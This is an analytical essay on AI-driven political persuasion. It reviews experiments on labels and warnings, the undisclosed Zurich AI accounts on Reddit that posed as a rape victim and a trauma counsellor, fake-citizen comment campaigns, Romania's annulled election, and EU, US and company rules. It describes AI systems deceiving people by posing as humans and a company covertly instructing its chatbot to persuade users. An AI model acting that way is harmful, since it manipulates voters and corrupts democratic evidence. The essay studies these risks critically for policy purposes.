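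What people accept may also differ from what they have good reason to accept. Voters may accept a result won by deception because nobody discovered the deception, or reject an honest one because the losing side says machines stole it.

### Labels and warnings

Many proposed laws would require campaigns to label anything an AI wrote. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read an AI-written message about a policy, such as paying college athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it.

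The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The labels made no detectable difference, although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label could plausibly have changed the effect by anywhere from a 1.7-point decrease to a 2-point increase. The researchers chose policies that people seldom discuss, so the result may carry over to ranked choice voting. But they ran the experiment in 2024, and calling the AI an expert may have offset some distrust.

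In an earlier experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, people did judge arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI author instead of a human one. But people can rate an argument poorly and still be persuaded by it. Labels also have more effect on images. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they reduced belief in an AI-generated image's implied claim by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. A photograph loses its value as evidence if a machine made it up, but the quality of an argument about vote transfers doesn't depend on who wrote it.

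Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them has a much larger effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss housing or other political questions with a model set up to change their minds. Some first read a short warning that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (probably between 37% and 60%). Also telling people which side the model would argue made no detectable difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

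If a warning halved the effect in the imaginary state, 800,000 conversations would convert about 41,500 voters instead of 80,000. The warning would hurt the campaign but make the result easier to accept, because a voter who read it and still voted yes would have little reason to feel tricked.

Accusations of bias have a similar but smaller effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources favouring the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of its maker's chief executive with a politician from that party. This reduced the persuasive effect by 28%, and the share who completely gave up the mistaken belief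 fell from 34% to 22%. In the transcripts, participants who had read the accusation wrote more and argued back more.

Opponents of ranked choice voting could make the same accusation, and it would be easy to believe because the parties already disagree about the system. The accusation might work even if the chatbot were completely fair, because in the experiment it left more people with a belief that economists think is wrong.

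### What people think of AI campaigns

Americans dislike most uses of AI in campaigns, and they dislike deceptive uses the most. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke asked 1,199 Americans about 15 uses in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). These are some of the results.

| Use of AI | Worries me | Breaks the norms of campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| Fake supporters on social media | 76% | 70% |
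| Automating interactions | 68% | 64% |
| Optimising advertisements | 64% | 58% |
| Targeting voters with data | 56% | 56% |
| Writing campaign material | 63% | 55% |
| Deciding where to spend resources | 50% | 48% |

The public seems to distinguish less sharply than philosophers do between fake supporters and automated interactions, which are what an open campaign's chatbot would provide. On both questions, responses to the two differed by less than ten percentage points. But respondents weren't told whether the interactions came with a label and a named sponsor, and they might object less to ones that did.

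A later experiment suggests that a label wouldn't remove the objection. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch told their 3,600 American and British participants exactly who would contact them and why. On seven-point scales, using an AI instead of a person made the contact about 0.6 points less acceptable and lowered opinions of the organisation behind it by about half a point. Openly trying to persuade people had similar effects. An open AI campaign would face both sets of effects, though their combined effect was no larger than their sum, and in Britain it was sometimes smaller. Participants imagined being contacted by an opponent on an issue they cared about deeply, so the reaction may be milder for vote transfers, which few people care deeply about.

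Disapproval may have few consequences. In a second experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, reading about deceptive uses of AI made people more worried but did not significantly change how fair they thought elections were. In a third, with 4,451 people, attributing the deception to one party did not significantly lower opinions of that party, even among its opponents. The main effect was on attitudes towards AI. In the second experiment, 38% of people who had read about the deception supported an immediate halt to developing powerful AI, compared with 29% of the control group.

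These results are only partly reassuring for reformers. A committee formed to pass one ballot measure lacks the loyal supporters who forgive a party. Reading a paragraph about deception in general would also anger people much less than learning that deception may have made their side lose a recent vote.

### Accepting a loss

Political scientists call people's willingness to accept a decision that went against them "losers' consent." Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on AI, in *AI and Collective Decisions*. In their system, an AI interviews people about their lives and views for 45 minutes, then places them on a chart by how strongly it predicts they support a policy. Other people can click on someone in the chart to hear clips of their voice and read about the experiences behind their opinion.

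The researchers randomly varied whether each of 181 participants did the interview and whether they saw the chart. Everyone then learned of decisions that went against their stated preferences, on issues such as raising the minimum wage. People who had explored the chart considered the process more legitimate and trusted it more. They also thought better of people who disagreed with them, but weren't consistently more eager to talk to those people.

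The study was small, and the decisions had no consequences for anyone. The AI also wasn't arguing for anything, so we can infer little about AI advocates from the findings. But the study does suggest that after a close vote, reformers could try letting the losing side hear from real people who had voted yes, which might make the outcome easier to accept. A campaign that had relied on invented people would have far fewer real ones to offer.

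AI-run deliberation also has a trust problem. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch described tasks in a public deliberation to 1,850 Germans, randomly saying that a human or an AI would do each one. When told an AI would do the task, people rated their willingness to take part 0.30 points lower on a seven-point scale, and expected lower quality by a similar amount. They particularly disliked having AI summarise discussions and organise arguments, the work that Landemore most wants it to do. They minded AI fact-checking much less. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no aversion.

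People who have used such systems are more positive. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, participants on Stanford's platform rated discussions with an automated moderator as highly as those with a human one on several measures. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments mostly felt that they influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure. But these people had agreed to take part, whereas in a referendum nearly everyone would judge an AI-run assembly from the outside, as the Germans did.

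### Undisclosed AI on Reddit

People were angrier when they discovered they had already been arguing with an AI. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view.

According to the researchers' abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, one model first guessed the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts in some cases. The system then drafted 16 replies, picked the best through a knockout tournament, and usually posted it within a few hours. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the analysis covers only the 478 that users didn't later delete. Comments tailored to the author earned a delta 18% of the time and untailored ones 17%,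 compared with 3% for human comments. No user raised a concern during the experiment that an AI might be writing the comments.

The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They reported that accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, although the researchers had reviewed every comment for ethical problems. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

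This was essentially a fake-citizen campaign that promoted no particular cause. It suggests that people can find an argument convincing and still feel wronged when they learn who made it. But the best-known complaints came from the moderators and the company. Nobody seems to have asked the people who awarded the deltas whether they wanted to take them back, and we would most like to know whether voters would withdraw their support in the same situation.

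### The comments in California

In June 2025, southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules to reduce sales of gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, though this kind of agenda item usually attracts fewer than ten. A consultant had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", to generate the opposition.

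GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* carries the original *Los Angeles Times* report. Its headline goes further than the evidence on both points. The report itself says it is unclear how the campaign used AI, and CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using it there, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

It is also unclear how many comments were fake. The agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them, but five replies are too few to estimate a rate for the other 20,000. Some messages were certainly odd, including several sent from one CiviClick address under different people's names and one that thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that the agency had written. CiviClick says it contacted over half a million people. If so, about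 4% of them would have had to respond for all the comments to be real, which is believable for a letter that takes a few clicks to send.

The comments' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board, and the consultant claimed credit for them. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any penalties on gas appliances. The margin was two votes, so any of these might have decided the outcome.

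Reformers who need a legislature's support face the same risk. A legislator who receives 20,000 letters about ranked choice voting can't easily tell whether they came from voters. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't sent them.

### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the second round, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Romanian intelligence documents had described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, along with paid influencers, although Georgescu had reported spending nothing.

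The court's ruling cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but it didn't identify particular AI-made content or estimate how many votes it changed. Coordinated accounts and paid influencers don't require AI. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that promotion was hidden much better than the claim that AI decided the first round.

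Georgescu called the annulment a coup. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said that courts should not annul an election based on classified intelligence alone and should specify the violations and the evidence. Romania held a new election in May 2025 without Georgescu, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

If a court lets the result of a tainted referendum stand, the losing side may feel cheated, and if it annuls the result without strong public evidence, the winning side will. Records of who paid for the campaign and what its accounts posted would at least give both sides evidence they could check.

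### How fake citizens harm real ones

When many people think about a reform separately and come to favour it, their support is persuasive partly because it is evidence that the reform may have merit. Schroeder and colleagues argue that this depends on people reaching their views independently. A swarm of AI accounts can post in several unconnected communities and like one another's posts, making it look as if groups that normally disagree have reached the same conclusion. Readers who believe this may then spread the false impression themselves.

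Letters from voters are weaker evidence of public support when officials know that they can be faked. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 50% chance that voters in the district widely support ranked choice voting. If they do, there is an 80% chance that 1,000 letters will arrive, and if they don't, the chance is 20%. When the letters arrive, the legislator should raise the estimate to 80%. But if fake letters increase the 20% chance to 70%, the same 1,000 letters should raise the estimate only to about 53%, even if every one of them is genuine.

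A group that invents 10,000 supporters may gain a little at first, but it gives opponents a good reason to ignore the real supporters who write later. Other groups can do the same damage, since a reform movement can't control who else runs fake accounts in its name. Opponents could even run such accounts in order to get caught. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads distrust, and that people may falsely accuse genuine users of being bots.

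Most of the harms described here are forecasts. Schroeder and colleagues call their account a set of "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms, advertisers and governments behave. During Russia's human-run Twitter operation in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome the limits on such operations, but they report no case of an AI swarm changing the result of a vote.

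The remedies are also imperfect. Platforms can look for accounts that act together in statistically unlikely ways, but real campaigners also post in bursts, often using the same wording. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove they are human while posting anonymously, though they warn that this could exclude people without identification. A reform group's simplest protection is a verifiable list of supporters who have agreed to let officials contact them. The air regulator in California would have learned much more from 500 such people than from 20,000 emails.

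### What the rules require

European law is stricter. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, covers referendums as well as elections. Advertisements must carry a label, name the sponsor and disclose any targeting. A campaign may use personal data to target people online only if they provided the data themselves and explicitly agreed to that use. It may not profile them using sensitive data such as their political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which makes it harder for any reform group there to reach an audience.

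Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since 2 February 2025, bans AI systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's decisions. But the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A court might not regard voting for a different electoral system as significant harm.

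The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act apply from 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must ensure that people are told they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Providers of image and text generators must also mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving existing generators more time to meet this marking requirement.

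American rules are looser and vary by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, requires anyone who uses automated accounts to influence votes to disclose that the accounts are automated. More than 20 states have laws on deepfakes in elections, but these mostly concern fabricated images or recordings of candidates and would seldom apply to written arguments about a voting system. Campaign finance laws generally require groups that spend on ballot measures to register and report their spending.

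AI companies also set their own rules. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning and lobbying altogether. Anthropic relaxed a similar ban in September 2025 and now prohibits deceptive political uses and voter targeting.

| Campaign | EU rules | State laws like California's | Company policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Legal if it identifies the AI and the sponsor | Legal if it identifies the bot | OpenAI prohibits it; Anthropic appears to permit it |
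| One-sided tailored | Legal only with a named sponsor and consent to targeting; needs no AI label if a person edits the text | Mostly legal | Both prohibit it |
| Fake-citizen | Illegal, since it hides both the sponsor and the AI | Illegal if the accounts hide that they are bots | Both prohibit it |
| Hidden-instruction | Uncertain; Article 5 might apply | Probably legal under bot laws, because users know it is a bot | Written for customers, not for the company itself |

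The rules fit the evidence poorly. Lawmakers most often require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, which has little effect. No rule in the table makes a chatbot give the kind of warning that roughly halved persuasion, though the European sponsor label comes closest. None of the rules requires a campaign to mention exhausted ballots.

Company policies are also easy to evade. A group can download a model and run it on its own computers, where no company can see how the group uses it. American campaigns used chatbots to text voters throughout 2026, so a written ban doesn't keep AI out of politics. A group that campaigns openly is the most likely to obey OpenAI's ban, because it has put its name on the chatbot.

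The hidden-instruction campaign is the hardest to regulate because the company that would have to enforce the policy is the one breaking it. Requiring a notice that users are talking to an AI wouldn't help, since they already know that. Velez and colleagues expect customers to punish a company that persuades them openly, but customers can't do that if they don't notice the campaign. Outside audits would have a better chance of catching it, especially if the auditors published their results before the vote.
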